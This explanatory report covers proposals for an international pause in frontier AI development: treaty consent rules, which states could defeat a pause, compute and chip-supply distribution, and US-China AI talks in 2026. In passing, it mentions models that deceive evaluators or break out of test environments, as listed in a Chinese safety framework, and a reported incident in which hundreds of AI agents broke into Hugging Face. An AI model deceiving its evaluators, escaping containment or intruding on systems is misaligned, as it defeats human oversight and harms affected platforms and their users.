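# An international pause in AI development: who would decide, and how states without a common regime could agree

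## What would it mean for states to agree on a pause in AI development?

In an international pause in AI development, states would agree to stop a defined part of frontier AI development for a limited time. Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time and their successors. A few companies, chiefly in the United States and China, do most of this work. No such agreement exists, though researchers have drafted texts for one, and more than a thousand employees of the leading companies have asked for the means to slow development.

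The case for a pause starts from the worry that developers may build systems that nobody can control. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit, makes the strongest version of this case in the *Summary* of its draft treaty, which says that catastrophe is the most likely outcome if anyone builds superhuman AI with present methods. A weaker premise can also support a pause. Capabilities may rise faster than people learn to understand and control the systems, and the extra time to learn would justify a delay.

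The main argument against a pause is that it would delay whatever benefits AI would have brought to medicine, science and economic growth, and that a state that stops while its rival continues loses ground. An agreement among all the capable states would address the concern about rivals, but the benefits would still be delayed. According to Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, this is why most proposals envision an end to the limits.

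The public demand for a pause dates from March 2023, when *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter from the nonprofit Future of Life Institute, asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. The letter asked for a public and verifiable pause that included all key actors, and for governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not act quickly (quoted in The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2023). Developers carried on. MIRI cites an estimate that by 2025 about 30 models had passed a level of training compute that GPT-4 was the first to pass. In October 2025 the institute published its *Statement on Superintelligence*, which calls for a prohibition on developing AI that significantly outperforms all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks, until there is broad scientific agreement that it can be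 done safely and strong public support. Its signatories include Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton and the political strategist Steve Bannon (Bloomberg, *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban*, 2025), and by July 2026 there were more than 71,000. That same month 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asks the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for slowing automated AI development.

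### Pausing, pacing and banning

These texts contain different proposals, and a state could accept one while refusing another. A *pause* is a temporary halt to a defined kind of AI development. *Pacing* means development continues but states or companies limit how fast capabilities rise, for instance by spacing out the largest training runs.

A permanent ban has no planned end. Finke cites a proposal that humanity should never develop certain levels of AI capability, which implies a treaty with no clause for loosening it. A pause needs a clause that raises the limit once a condition is met, such as a date being reached or experts finding that the risk has fallen far enough. Finke calls this a *relaxation condition*. A condition that ends the agreement altogether is a *termination condition*. Under the general law of treaties, the parties can end any treaty, including a ban, at any time if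 all of them consent, so the legal difference is only that the parties to a pause agree in advance on how its limits can be loosened or ended.

In these terms, the 2025 superintelligence statement calls for a pause of unknown length, although it uses the word "prohibition". It sets two conditions for lifting the prohibition but no deadline for meeting them.

A limit on uses forbids particular applications of AI but does not restrict its development. As a first step, MIRI suggests such a limit for the United States and China, in the form of a joint commitment not to use AI for purposes such as cyber attacks on critical infrastructure. Both governments could fully keep that commitment while their companies trained ever larger models.

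### What exactly would stop

States that agree on a pause have to specify what they are pausing. Proposals so far would restrict the size of training runs, a class of research, or the development of systems with a prohibited capability.

Size means *compute*, the computing power used to train or run an AI system. To train a model, a developer passes huge amounts of text and other data through it and uses arithmetic to adjust billions of internal numbers. People in the field measure compute by counting either floating-point operations (FLOP), each roughly one addition or multiplication, or the chips that perform them. A *compute threshold* is an amount of training compute above which a rule applies. The rule may require the developer to report the training run, admit inspectors, or not start the run.

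MIRI's draft would require reporting and monitoring for training runs above 10^22 FLOP (a 1 followed by 22 zeros). It would forbid any run above 10^24, and any further training of a finished model above 10^23. The draft measures hardware against the H100, an Nvidia chip that performs roughly 10^15 operations a second at its best. Sixteen H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to run at full speed for about two years to reach 10^24. GPT-4, from early 2023, took more than 10^25, at least ten times what the draft permits. The ban would therefore cover runs well below the frontier, including runs smaller than ones a signatory's companies may have finished years ago.

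A compute threshold has a major advantage, which is that chips can be counted, but compute is only one ingredient in AI progress. As Finke points out, even a cap below the amount of compute that developers commonly use does not stop progress, because better training data and algorithms keep increasing what developers can achieve with the same compute. A cap by itself is therefore closer to pacing than to a pause, even if the agreement calls it a pause.

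This is why some proposals also restrict research. Article VIII of the MIRI draft would restrict work on methods that significantly raise the capabilities of general-purpose systems or dramatically cut the compute they need, along with work on more efficient AI chips and on training spread over many separate sites. Narrow applications such as medical diagnosis would remain unrestricted. The signatories of the 2026 employee statement worry about a narrower kind of research, in which AI systems do the work that produces more capable AI systems. The field calls this loop *recursive self-improvement*. A rule against a class of research targets the source of progress more directly than a cap on compute does, but the class is hard to define. Somebody has to decide whether a new training method is a significant advance or routine engineering, and the people best placed to judge often work for the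 companies under the rule.

The third approach is to forbid an outcome. The superintelligence statement forbids the development of systems with a stated level of ability, without restricting chips or methods. This comes closest to addressing what people fear, but it is also the hardest to apply, because nobody can test a system for a forbidden ability before the system exists, and developers disagree about which current projects count as steps towards it. A government could therefore endorse the statement without stopping any project. Finke describes much the same tension in the conditions for ending a pause. A condition that tracks the real risk is usually hard to verify, while one that is easy to verify, such as a date, may have little to do with the risk.

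### Why it takes consent

No world legislature can order states to pause AI development. The United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969) sets out the rules for treaties. It defines a *party* as a state that has consented to a treaty and for which the treaty is in force. Article 26 obliges parties to carry out the treaty in good faith. Under Article 34, a treaty creates neither duties nor rights for a non-party without that state's consent, and Article 35 requires the state to accept any duty expressly and in writing. Parties cannot get around this by force, because Article 52 makes a treaty void if it was brought about by a threat or use of force in breach of the UN Charter.

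If the United States and China agreed on a pause and India stayed out, an Indian company could train a model of any size without India breaking any promise. Similarly, India's 1998 nuclear tests did not violate the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the 1968 agreement to stop the spread of nuclear weapons, because India had never joined it.

There are exceptions, but they offer little help here. Article 38 allows a treaty rule to bind states outside the treaty if it becomes custom, a practice that states generally follow because they regard it as law. States have no practice of halting AI development that could become custom. The UN Security Council can also impose duties on every UN member, but members accepted that power when they joined, and the United States, China, Russia, France and Britain can each veto its use.

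The consent rule applies to the Vienna Convention too, and some of the states that matter most to a pause have not consented to it. The Dutch Treaty Database's *Vienna Convention on the law of treaties* lists the United States as having signed in April 1970 but not ratified. China and Russia are parties, while India, France and the United Arab Emirates do not appear in the table. These gaps matter less than they might seem to, because the US State Department considers many of the Convention's provisions to be customary law, as quoted in the American Society of International Law's *Benchbook on International Law* (2014). The rule on non-parties also has a basis outside the Convention, since a scholarly commentary, *Article 34*, derives it from the sovereignty and independence of states.

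Treaties bind states, but companies do most of the training. MIRI's draft therefore has each party promise not to conduct forbidden training or permit it within its jurisdiction. Each government would then have to stop its own companies through domestic law. If it failed, Article 27 of the Convention would prevent it from citing domestic law as an excuse.

A state that doesn't sign a pause treaty remains free to continue development, and its progress may also weaken the obligations of the states that did sign. Article 62 allows a party to leave a treaty after a fundamental change of circumstances, under strict conditions, and Finke thinks a non-signatory gaining a realistic chance of overtaking the signatories would be one likely basis for doing so. But Article 62 covers only changes that the parties did not foresee, and everyone who drafts a pause today foresees this one. A cautious government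 would therefore want an express right to withdraw, which both MIRI's draft and Finke's recommended design provide.

Cheating has a similar effect. Article 60 lets any other party suspend the treaty for itself if one party's breach radically changes the position of all the others. A breach of an AI pause would probably do so, since a party that secretly resumed training could gain a lead over every state that complied.

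### Regimes and groupings

A lasting pause would need a *governance regime*, which is the whole set of rules, bodies and procedures that a group of states accepts for one subject. A treaty text is only part of this. Nuclear safeguards are the usual example. States without nuclear weapons promise in the Non-Proliferation Treaty not to acquire them, and inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency check their nuclear material. Frontier AI has no such regime. Several international groupings discuss AI among many other subjects, and three of them come up repeatedly in arguments about who should decide on a pause.

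The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) brings together mostly wealthy market economies to compare policies and set standards, many of them voluntary. The G7 is an informal group of seven wealthy democracies (Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States), and the European Union also takes part in its meetings. The OECD and the G7 have both issued AI principles that are not legally binding.

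BRICS Brasil, the website of Brazil's 2025 chairmanship, describes BRICS as a political and diplomatic coordination forum for countries of the Global South. It lists eleven members: the original five that gave the group its name (Brazil, Russia, India, China and South Africa) plus Egypt, Ethiopia, Indonesia, Iran, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates. The Presidency of South Africa gave the same list before the September 2026 summit in New Delhi. Ten of these states have certainly joined, but Saudi Arabia's membership is doubtful. It was invited in 2023 and, according to The Indian Express' *Why Saudi Arabia engages with BRICS without formally joining it* (2026), has yet to accept formally. It attended the New Delhi summit as an invited country. The paper connects the hesitation with Riyadh's reliance on American weapons and with technology and civil nuclear agreements it is still negotiating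 with Washington.

BRICS has no founding treaty or permanent secretariat, and its members decide by consensus, so membership would not commit any of them to a pause that the others favoured. The United States belongs to the OECD and the G7, but China, India, Russia and the United Arab Emirates belong to neither. None of the three groups includes both the United States and China.

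## Which states could defeat a pause by staying out?

A pause does not need the consent of every state. If Colombia or Ethiopia stayed out, frontier development would still stop, because neither has a company that could continue it. A *necessary state* is one whose refusal would by itself defeat the purpose of a pause. The test is whether that state, if all the others paused, could build a model better than the best existing one before the others could respond.

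Whether a state could defeat a pause by staying out depends on how long it would need to reach the frontier at which the others paused, and how long they would need to notice and restart their work. Finke considers a holdout that has just acquired enough chips for a training run at the treaty's limit and is starting to build a data centre for them. The fastest-built frontier data centre so far took about four months, so he recommends requiring parties to give four months' notice before withdrawing. Parties that kept their data centres intact could probably restart sooner.

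Even if the pausing states respond in time, their obvious response is to resume development, which ends the pause. A longer pause therefore needs more states to join, because a state that needs ten months to reach the frontier can't defeat a six-month pause but can defeat a three-year one, even if everyone anticipates it.

Only states whose companies build frontier models could defeat a pause quickly and alone. A state can also matter to a pause if it controls a step in the manufacture of AI chips, has the money and engineers to catch up later, or hosts large data centres, to which a company could move its work if its own government paused.

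### How far behind are Chinese models?

Every model at the frontier since 2023 has come from the United States, according to Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI models and hardware. Its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines a model's results on many tests into one score. For each day, Epoch measured China's lag as the time since the best American score was no higher than the best Chinese score, treating scores within one point as equal. The lag averaged seven months, with a low of four months and a peak of 14 in May 2024, when a Chinese model first passed GPT-4. When the data end, in December 2025, no Chinese model had passed OpenAI's o3, released that April.

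Epoch AI's newer estimate covers *open-weight* models, which anyone can run or train further because the developer has published their weights, the internal numbers that training adjusts. Epoch found that since January 2026 the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months, or 8 ECI points. This measures China's position only indirectly. Nearly all leading Chinese models had open weights when Epoch made its earlier comparison, but *2028* (2026), a policy paper by Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, says that Chinese laboratories now seem to be keeping their best models closed. If so, the strongest Chinese models may be closer to the frontier than the open-weight figure suggests.

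The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, estimates that China trails the United States in AI by about 6.5 months, according to ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака*. Such estimates differ partly because companies release models at intervals, and two models rarely have the same score. As scaling01 explains in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, an analyst can match a Chinese model with the frontier model that scores just above or just below it, which gives an error in one direction or the other, or compare smooth lines fitted to both countries' scores.

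Stanford University's AI Index put the gap between the top American and Chinese models at 2.7% (Caixin Global, 2026). The percentage comes from Arena, which ranks models by which answers people prefer. In March 2026 the top American model had 1,503 points and the top Chinese model had 1,464 (Heffernan, 2026, *United States vs China*). On the usual scale for such ratings, a 39-point lead means that people prefer the leader's answer about 56% of the time. That is a narrow lead in everyday conversation, but it doesn't measure how many months China would need to match the best American system at research or hacking.

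The test depends on China's lag in time, which estimates put at about four to seven months. That lag has not grown since 2024, so Chinese developers have improved at roughly the American pace or faster. If they kept that pace while everyone else paused, they would catch up in well under a year. Any pause longer than that would therefore need China to take part, unless its progress depends on American models, which would no longer be improving.

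### Chips and the places that host them

Compute is more unevenly distributed than model quality. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, 72% of the AI compute supplied since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips China makes itself. That leaves about 18% for all other countries. The American share has been growing and reached 78% of new supply in the first half of 2026, according to Banyan Hill's *Chart of the Week*, which uses Epoch's data.

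A state with a small share of the world's AI chips can still have enough to defeat a pause. IFP estimates that China has access to the equivalent of 4.6 million H100 chips, counting legal imports, smuggled chips, domestic production and foreign cloud services. The largest training run in the data behind Epoch AI's comparison is for Grok 4, an American model from July 2025. It used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, though that figure is speculative. A twentieth of China's compute, running at full speed, could do that much computation in less than a month. In practice, training runs reach only part of full speed, and many of China's chips are in data centres too small for such a run. Huawei's data centre in Inner Mongolia has about 7% of the capacity of the largest American one, by Epoch AI's estimate. Even with these limits, China clearly has enough chips to continue if others stop.

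The national shares also count chips by location, which does not determine who uses them, as *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) points out. Five American companies owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI. Many of the chips in other countries therefore belong to firms that an American pause could bind.

Chinese companies also rent chips abroad. ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* estimates that rented foreign compute makes up a fifth of China's supply, and a third of what it can use to train its most advanced models. Anthropic cites a Financial Times report that Alibaba and ByteDance train their flagship models in Southeast Asian data centres, on American chips that US companies may not sell to China. In November 2026 the US Commerce Department issued a rule against this, which requires suppliers to get a licence before shipping chips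 to any foreign data centre that gives Chinese companies access to more than roughly 760 H100s' worth of compute.

The same thing could happen under a pause. A company whose government had paused could rent a data centre in a state that had not, so a treaty would have to cover what companies do abroad as well as what happens on each party's territory. The possible hosts include states that rarely appear in discussions of AI rivalry. The November rule places stricter controls on all advanced AI chips specifically for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil.

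The United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia are also becoming hosts, and they can obtain enough chips for a large training run. In November 2025 the US authorised G42, an Emirati company, and HUMAIN, a Saudi one, to buy up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips (Soliman, 2026, *US Authorizes Chips for the UAE, Saudi Arabia*). The GB300 is faster than the H100, but even 35,000 H100s running at full speed could match Grok 4's training compute in under six months.

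The Gulf states lack a developer near the frontier. The Emirati model Falcon-40B scored 102 on Epoch's index in 2023, when GPT-4 scored 126. A final training run also comes after many smaller experiments, which need compute and experienced researchers. A Gulf state probably could not soon surpass, by itself, the most capable models that existed when a pause began, but it could enable a foreign company to do so.

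### The states that make the chips possible

The Taiwanese company TSMC fabricates almost every leading AI chip, according to Stanford HAI (2026). TSMC in turn depends on other countries. The Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the finest circuits, South Korean companies make most of the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need, and Japan supplies machines and materials. China accounts for about 90% of the rare earths that semiconductor production requires, according to *New report shows US chip industry's reliance on China* (Ruberry, 2026).

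None of the four allied suppliers has a company at the frontier, so none could defeat a pause by staying out alone. But a supplier and a buyer could defeat one by staying out together. If Taiwan kept selling chips while India or the Emirates kept building AI, the buyer would not be limited to the chips it had when the pause began.

The suppliers' consent matters more because of what they could withhold. Huawei will produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, by Epoch AI's estimate, and its share could fall to around 1% by 2028 without foreign memory. If China stayed outside the pause and these suppliers cut it off, it would have to work mostly with the chips it already had. CNAS (2026), another Washington think tank, notes that new chip factories take years to build, so China could not replace the suppliers quickly. Withholding chips would therefore do little to stop a holdout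 that needed only months of further development, but it would greatly hinder one that needed years.

Governments may also have less control over these steps than the locations of companies and plants suggest. *AI supply chain country report* (Liu and Turobov, 2026) distinguishes the country where a company is headquartered from the country where production takes place. Swiss companies, for example, hold nine positions in the AI supply chain, but only one involves production in Switzerland. Neither a headquarters nor a plant in a country proves by itself that the government there controls the activity. A supplier state that joined a pause would still need laws that covered its companies' foreign plants, and cooperation from the states that host them.

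### Twelve states compared

France, Britain, India and Russia have no frontier developer of their own and no monopoly in the chip supply chain. They matter for what they could do during a long pause. In May 2025 the French company Mistral released a model that scored 135 on Epoch AI's index, about what Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet had scored seven months earlier, though with a wide margin of error. Much of Google DeepMind is in Britain, and Epoch lists its models under both Britain and the United States, but Google owns the company, so an American pause would cover it.

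None of these states is forecast to have a large share of the world's compute. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* assumes that in 2031 Europe will have about 5%, China 15%, and all countries outside Europe, China and the United States about 11% combined. But as methods improve, reaching a fixed frontier takes less compute every year.

| State | What it has | Could it pass a frozen frontier alone? | Group |
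|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Every frontier model since 2023; 72% of AI compute supplied since 2022 | Yes, at once | OECD |
| China | Models about 4 to 7 months behind; about 10% of AI compute | Yes, probably within a year or so | BRICS |
| Taiwan | Fabrication of almost every leading AI chip | No, but it could supply another holdout | Neither |
| Netherlands | Machines for printing the finest circuits | No, but it could help another state make chips over several years | OECD |
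| South Korea | High-bandwidth memory | No, but it could supply another holdout | OECD |
| Japan | Chipmaking machines and materials; a marginal share of AI supercomputers | No, but it could help another state make chips | OECD |
| United Arab Emirates | Access to advanced US chips through G42; money | Not soon, but it could host a foreign developer | BRICS |
| Saudi Arabia | Access to advanced US chips through HUMAIN; money | Not soon, but it could host a foreign developer | BRICS (membership doubtful) |
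| France | Mistral; a marginal share of AI clusters | Only in a long pause | OECD |
| United Kingdom | Google DeepMind's researchers; a marginal share of AI supercomputers | Only in a long pause | OECD |
| India | A large pool of engineers | Only in a long pause | BRICS |
| Russia | Engineers, but poor access to advanced chips | Unlikely without a supplier | BRICS |

The entries in the third column are judgements, and those for India and Russia are based mainly on neither country having a developer near the frontier.

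Membership of the OECD or BRICS is a poor guide to which states could defeat a pause. The OECD includes the United States and three of the chip suppliers, and BRICS includes China, but many members of each group make no difference to frontier AI development. Taiwan belongs to neither, though the American and Chinese AI industries have both relied on its factories. Finke's example assumes that the signatories are the members of NATO plus China. That group includes the United States, China and the Netherlands, but not Taiwan, South Korea or Japan.

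An agreement between the United States and China alone would cover more frontier training than either group could. The two countries account for nearly all estimated frontier training compute in Epoch's database of notable models, according to an analysis by Poleg.

### Could the United States slow down alone?

*America First*, a response to the 2026 employee statement by the newsletter writer mtslive, argues that the United States could slow down without China's consent to a treaty if China could not overtake it. American companies complain that Chinese laboratories make progress by copying American models. If that is true, mtslive argues, slowing the American models would slow the Chinese ones too.

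This copying, called *distillation*, involves training one model on the outputs of another. Anthropic accuses Chinese laboratories of using thousands of fraudulent accounts to collect such outputs from American models. Anthropic competes with the companies it accuses, and China has rejected similar accusations from the US. Heffernan reports that the United States has about 16 times as much compute for training as China, which by IFP's analysis should give it a lead of about 13 months. The actual lead is about half that, and IFP attributes the difference to distillation.

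These numbers support a slowdown better than a full stop. If American companies kept improving their models at half speed, a follower that relied on copying would have less to copy and might slow down too. If the American companies stopped altogether, Chinese companies could keep learning from the existing models until they matched them. To go further, the Chinese companies would need to do their own research. They are capable of this, and Mtslive acknowledges that American laboratories have adopted several techniques that Chinese ones pioneered. On IFP's figures, a unilateral American stop would be fairly safe for about six months. After that, its safety would depend on how fast China can advance without a leader to follow, which nobody has measured. Mtslive calls the whole argument speculation and suggests measuring how much of each foreign model's ability comes from American ones.

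Published weights weaken the American position further. In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot released the weights of its model Kimi K3, and no government can recall them. Any developer with enough chips can now start from that model instead of training one from scratch, so France, India or the Emirates would begin much closer to the frontier than their own past models suggest. This is a good reason for a pause to restrict further training of finished models, as MIRI's draft does. But Kimi K3 may lag further behind the frontier in the abilities that worry governments most. According to Heffernan, a joint American and British assessment found it significantly weaker than the latest American models at cyber tasks.

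The United States could also try to lengthen its lead before pausing. Anthropic thinks a lead of 12 to 24 months is possible if Washington stops chip smuggling, foreign rentals and distillation. ChinaTalk estimates that ending foreign rentals would add about six months, but doubts that the Commerce Department will enforce its new rule. Anthropic wants the lead so that democracies can set the rules for AI and negotiate with China from strength, and does not propose using it to pause. If a government did use it to pause, it would have a year or two at most before it had to resume development or get China's agreement. The 2025 superintelligence statement calls for a halt that could last much longer.

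## What have the United States and China said and agreed?

The United States and China have agreed to discuss the risks of AI and to warn each other of serious incidents. Neither has agreed to limit development. Their presidents met three times in 2026, in Beijing in May, in Washington in September and in Shenzhen in November. Both governments announced the September results in writing, but the most specific claim about Shenzhen comes from what American officials told reporters afterwards.

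### The September texts

The May summit produced little on AI. Chinese officials announced afterwards that the two countries would pursue a dialogue, but Associated Press' *A Global AI Safety Strategy Depends on Cooperation* (2026) reported in mid-September that the dialogue had made little progress. On 20 September US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met Chinese officials in Manhattan and proposed a system for the two countries to alert each other to AI incidents. Stanciuc's *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (2026) reports that the discussion did not cover chip export controls.

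Xi Jinping then visited Washington from 23 to 25 September, and the two governments announced the results the next day. *Urgent* (2026), from China's state news agency Xinhua, lists two agreements on AI. The countries would establish a dialogue to exchange views on AI's risks and benefits, with the next round in November, and a communication channel for AI-related incidents. Xinhua's text does not define an incident or restrict what either country may build.

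The American version has the same two items but uses the term "super intelligence". CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that the White House announced that the leaders had agreed to use this term for artificial intelligence. Washington calls the talks the U.S.-China Super Intelligence Dialogue. Xinhua's text uses "artificial intelligence". The Chinese Foreign Ministry said only that it "attaches importance" to Trump's term, according to CNA's *China says it 'respects' Trump's 'super intelligence' switch from AI* (2026).

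The Trump administration now uses "super intelligence", or SI, for AI of every kind, so the dialogue's title does not mean that the two governments are discussing the systems that the 2025 superintelligence statement would prohibit.

### What the presidents agreed in Shenzhen

In a speech in New York on 10 November, Bessent said he expected the two sides to use their next meeting to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement in command of the technology, according to HeadTopics' *Scott Bessent Previews US-China AI Dialogue Ahead of Shenzhen Talks* (2026). Testing before release is the item on the public agenda closest to the development of frontier models, but exchanging practices would still leave each government free to decide what its companies build.

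Trump and Xi met on 19 November, during the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reproduces the Chinese account from Xinhua, in which Xi called on both countries to communicate and coordinate more against AI's safety risks and to always keep AI under human control. The two sides also agreed to write an action plan for what they call a constructive relationship of strategic stability. The United States had not published its own account when NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War* appeared shortly after the meeting.

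Bessent was more specific the next day. He told the television channel CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions AI makes, and that AI should not be autonomous "for major military actions" (The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). According to VOA, the American government's international broadcaster, no written statement released after the talks includes this agreement. Xi's public remark about human control is compatible with Bessent's account but does not mention weapons or military decisions.

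Bessent's description also leaves the scope of the understanding open. A rule about *any* military decision could cover a single drone choosing a target, while a rule about *major* military actions might cover only the order to begin an operation. The governments would have to choose between these rules in a written text. Neither government has publicly explained how the understanding would work or be monitored, as TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* points out.

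Trump went further than Bessent, telling reporters that he and Xi had agreed on some "joint guardrails". He told Fox News that both wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes" and would work on them together (Frudd (2026), in *Trump And Xi Agreed AI ‘Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous’*). He did not specify the rules. The military understanding, at least, would limit how the two countries use AI and leave their companies free to train larger models. Bessent presented it as separate from the competition, in which he said the United States must stay ahead.

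### Has the dialogue met, and does the channel exist?

The United States and China have held one AI dialogue, if September's trade talks count. China's Commerce Ministry announced on 24 September that the two sides had held their first AI dialogue under their trade consultation mechanism, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). But Yeni Şafak's later *China hails US AI dialogue as pathway for global governance* reports that the US administration plans *inaugural* talks in November, so the two governments may differ on whether the September talks were the first.

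The Taiwanese newspaper United Daily News reported that the next session would take place on 27 November (*中美人工智慧對話 登場*). According to the same report, Bessent and the Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng chaired the September session. Neither government seems to have publicly confirmed that the November session took place.

The two countries have promised an incident channel but have not yet set it up. In November Bessent still described it as something they had agreed to establish, and Phoenix TV's *贝森特：美方将在深圳APEC会议期间同中方重点磋商“超级智能* (2026) reported that he hoped to build it with China. A week later, public statements still did not identify who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert (EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026)).

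Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that before such a channel could work, each country would need to make its own AI companies report serious incidents. The governments would then need to agree on how serious an incident must be before one warns the other, and would probably need technical staff for the work. Triolo's example of a likely trigger is an AI agent, a system that carries out tasks by itself, breaking into websites in either country. In July 2026 nearly 700 agents built on OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models.

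The two governments have made more progress on a separate military channel. In September they also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, and a working group of the two militaries met in Washington on 2 and 3 November (Global Times' *China, US hold military maritime safety talks in Shanghai* (2026)).

### The American case against a pause

Trump mainly objects that regulation could make the United States lose its lead. He told the other APEC leaders in Shenzhen that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, and anything that would stifle it (Hürriyet Daily News (2026)). In September he had written that whoever wins AI wins, and that the only guardrail the country needs is a strong and smart president.

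Frudd also quotes Trump as open to "reasonable" rules, provided they do not destroy trillions of dollars of value. This fits his APEC speech if by "globalist" he meant rules made by an international body. That reading would leave room for a deal between Washington and Beijing. But Trump has not explained how "reasonable" rules differ from "globalist" ones, and he does not offer to slow development in any of these remarks.

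Bessent has made a narrower argument about security. He says that attackers are using Chinese models, and that the best defence is for American laboratories to stay at the frontier. This is a good argument against the United States pausing alone, but a weaker one against a joint pause, because China would also stop producing more capable models. It would still have some force under a joint pause, because attackers could keep using already released models while American companies could not train better ones for defence.

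David Sacks, who co-chairs Trump's council of science and technology advisers, objects to a joint pause. He told Fox News that China has "already rejected" slowing the most advanced AI, and that the United States could not check whether China was keeping any promise it made, the Associated Press reports. He contrasted this with nuclear agreements with the Soviet Union, saying, "In this case, we don't have trust and we can't verify."

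If Sacks is right about checking, a pause could end up binding only the country that honoured it. His remark doesn't settle the technical question of how well outsiders could detect forbidden training. His claim that China has already refused is easier to test against the public record, which doesn't show a refusal.

In November, Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic member of the House of Representatives, took a different view from the administration and called on Congress to urgently pause advanced AI development, according to VOA.

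### Has China refused to slow down?

The closest China has come to a refusal is an answer at a Foreign Ministry press conference. On 12 September Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, published an essay asking the United States and China to agree on a "speed limit" for AI. Two days later Reuters asked the ministry about such calls, and about Amodei's claim that a Chinese lead would threaten American security. The spokesman, Guo Jiakun, replied that fearmongering and confrontation would only disrupt the global governance of AI.

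In *Trump, Xi are unlikely to agree to AI slowdown*, Forlini (2026) interprets this reply as a rejection. *Trump hails ‘very productive’ talks with China’s Xi* (ChinaTechNews, 2026), a reprint of an Al Jazeera report, also describes both presidents as rebuffing calls to slow down. But Poe Zhao, an analyst of Chinese technology, told The Indian Express that the ministry was responding to how Amodei had framed the issue and took no position on any particular way of slowing development.

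Zhao's reading is closer to what Guo said. On the public evidence, Beijing has neither accepted nor refused a pause. Sacks may know of a private refusal, but the report of his remarks gives no evidence of one. Taking no position also leaves Chinese companies free to continue, so for now it differs little in practice from a refusal.

Before the September summit, Yuyuantantian, a social media account linked to Chinese state media, posted that substantive talks could take place only after the United States had shown that its safety rules work on its own companies. The post isn't an official position, but it is a hint of what China might ask for first. If Beijing adopted this condition, domestic regulation in the United States would become a precondition for a pause, and Trump has resisted such regulation.

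China's Foreign Ministry has been much more positive about dialogue. On 28 September Guo called the new talks an "important pathway" and repeated that the United Nations should have the central role in governing AI. China also launched its own World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization in July. Trump would presumably call a central role for the UN globalist regulation, so even if both governments wanted a pause, they would start from opposite views on who should run it.

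### What Chinese rules cover

Chinese officials recognise the dangers that lead others to call for a pause. The AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0, from a national technical committee on cybersecurity known as TC260, lists recursive self-improvement, models that deceive their evaluators and models that break out of test environments. It also recommends that developers validate safety during training. But the framework is guidance, as Zhao explains, and gives no independent evaluator a legal right to follow a model's training.

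China's binding rules on generative AI, the Interim Measures for Generative AI Services, apply when a company offers a service to the public in mainland China. Regulators can then examine how the company trained the model, including its data and algorithms. But they seem to have no clear way under these rules to stop a company from training a model that it keeps to itself. Recursive self-improvement would happen in models used only inside a laboratory, so China would probably need new domestic rules to carry out a pause.

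Each government tends to see the other's models as the danger, so official concern does not by itself lead to agreement. In September Chen Yixin, the head of China's Ministry of State Security, singled out Anthropic's and OpenAI's models as possible weapons against Chinese infrastructure. Bessent said much the same about Chinese models two months later.

### How Chinese scholars answer calls for a pause

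In June 2026 Anthropic proposed that leading laboratories in several countries slow or pause frontier development together, if each could verify that the others were doing the same. *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026), an analysis from Fudan University in Shanghai, gives practical and commercial reasons for doubting the proposal.

The commercial argument concerns Anthropic's motives. On 1 June, Anthropic filed confidentially to sell shares to the public at a valuation close to $1 trillion. It published its proposal three days later and released two new models on 9 June. The Fudan analysis suggests that warnings about powerful AI also advertise the company's technology to investors, and that a pause would protect Anthropic from new competitors. A professor at the University of Hong Kong, quoted by Forlini, made a similar complaint about Amodei's September essay,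 which he saw as an attempt to hold on to a vanishing lead over China. These suspicions are reasonable and help to explain why the proposals have been poorly received in China, but they have no bearing on whether a pause would make anyone safer.

Fudan's analysts argue that no pause could cover all the thousands of startups, universities and open-source groups that develop AI. This objection matters less for frontier AI, since very few organisations have enough compute to train the largest models. The analysts also argue that the technology would pass through several generations while governments negotiated. This objection is harder to answer, since even a compute threshold would gradually go out of date.

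The Fudan analysts largely agree with Sacks about verification. They argue that companies can train models covertly in private data centres, and that outsiders would struggle to detect new algorithms. Sacks's concern is that the United States could not check China, but the analysts also see a problem with checking the United States. In May the US Defense Department announced agreements with eight technology companies to deploy their AI on classified military networks, which the analysts think will make leading American work harder to monitor. Verification would therefore have to reassure Beijing as well as Washington.

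### How chip controls affect the bargaining

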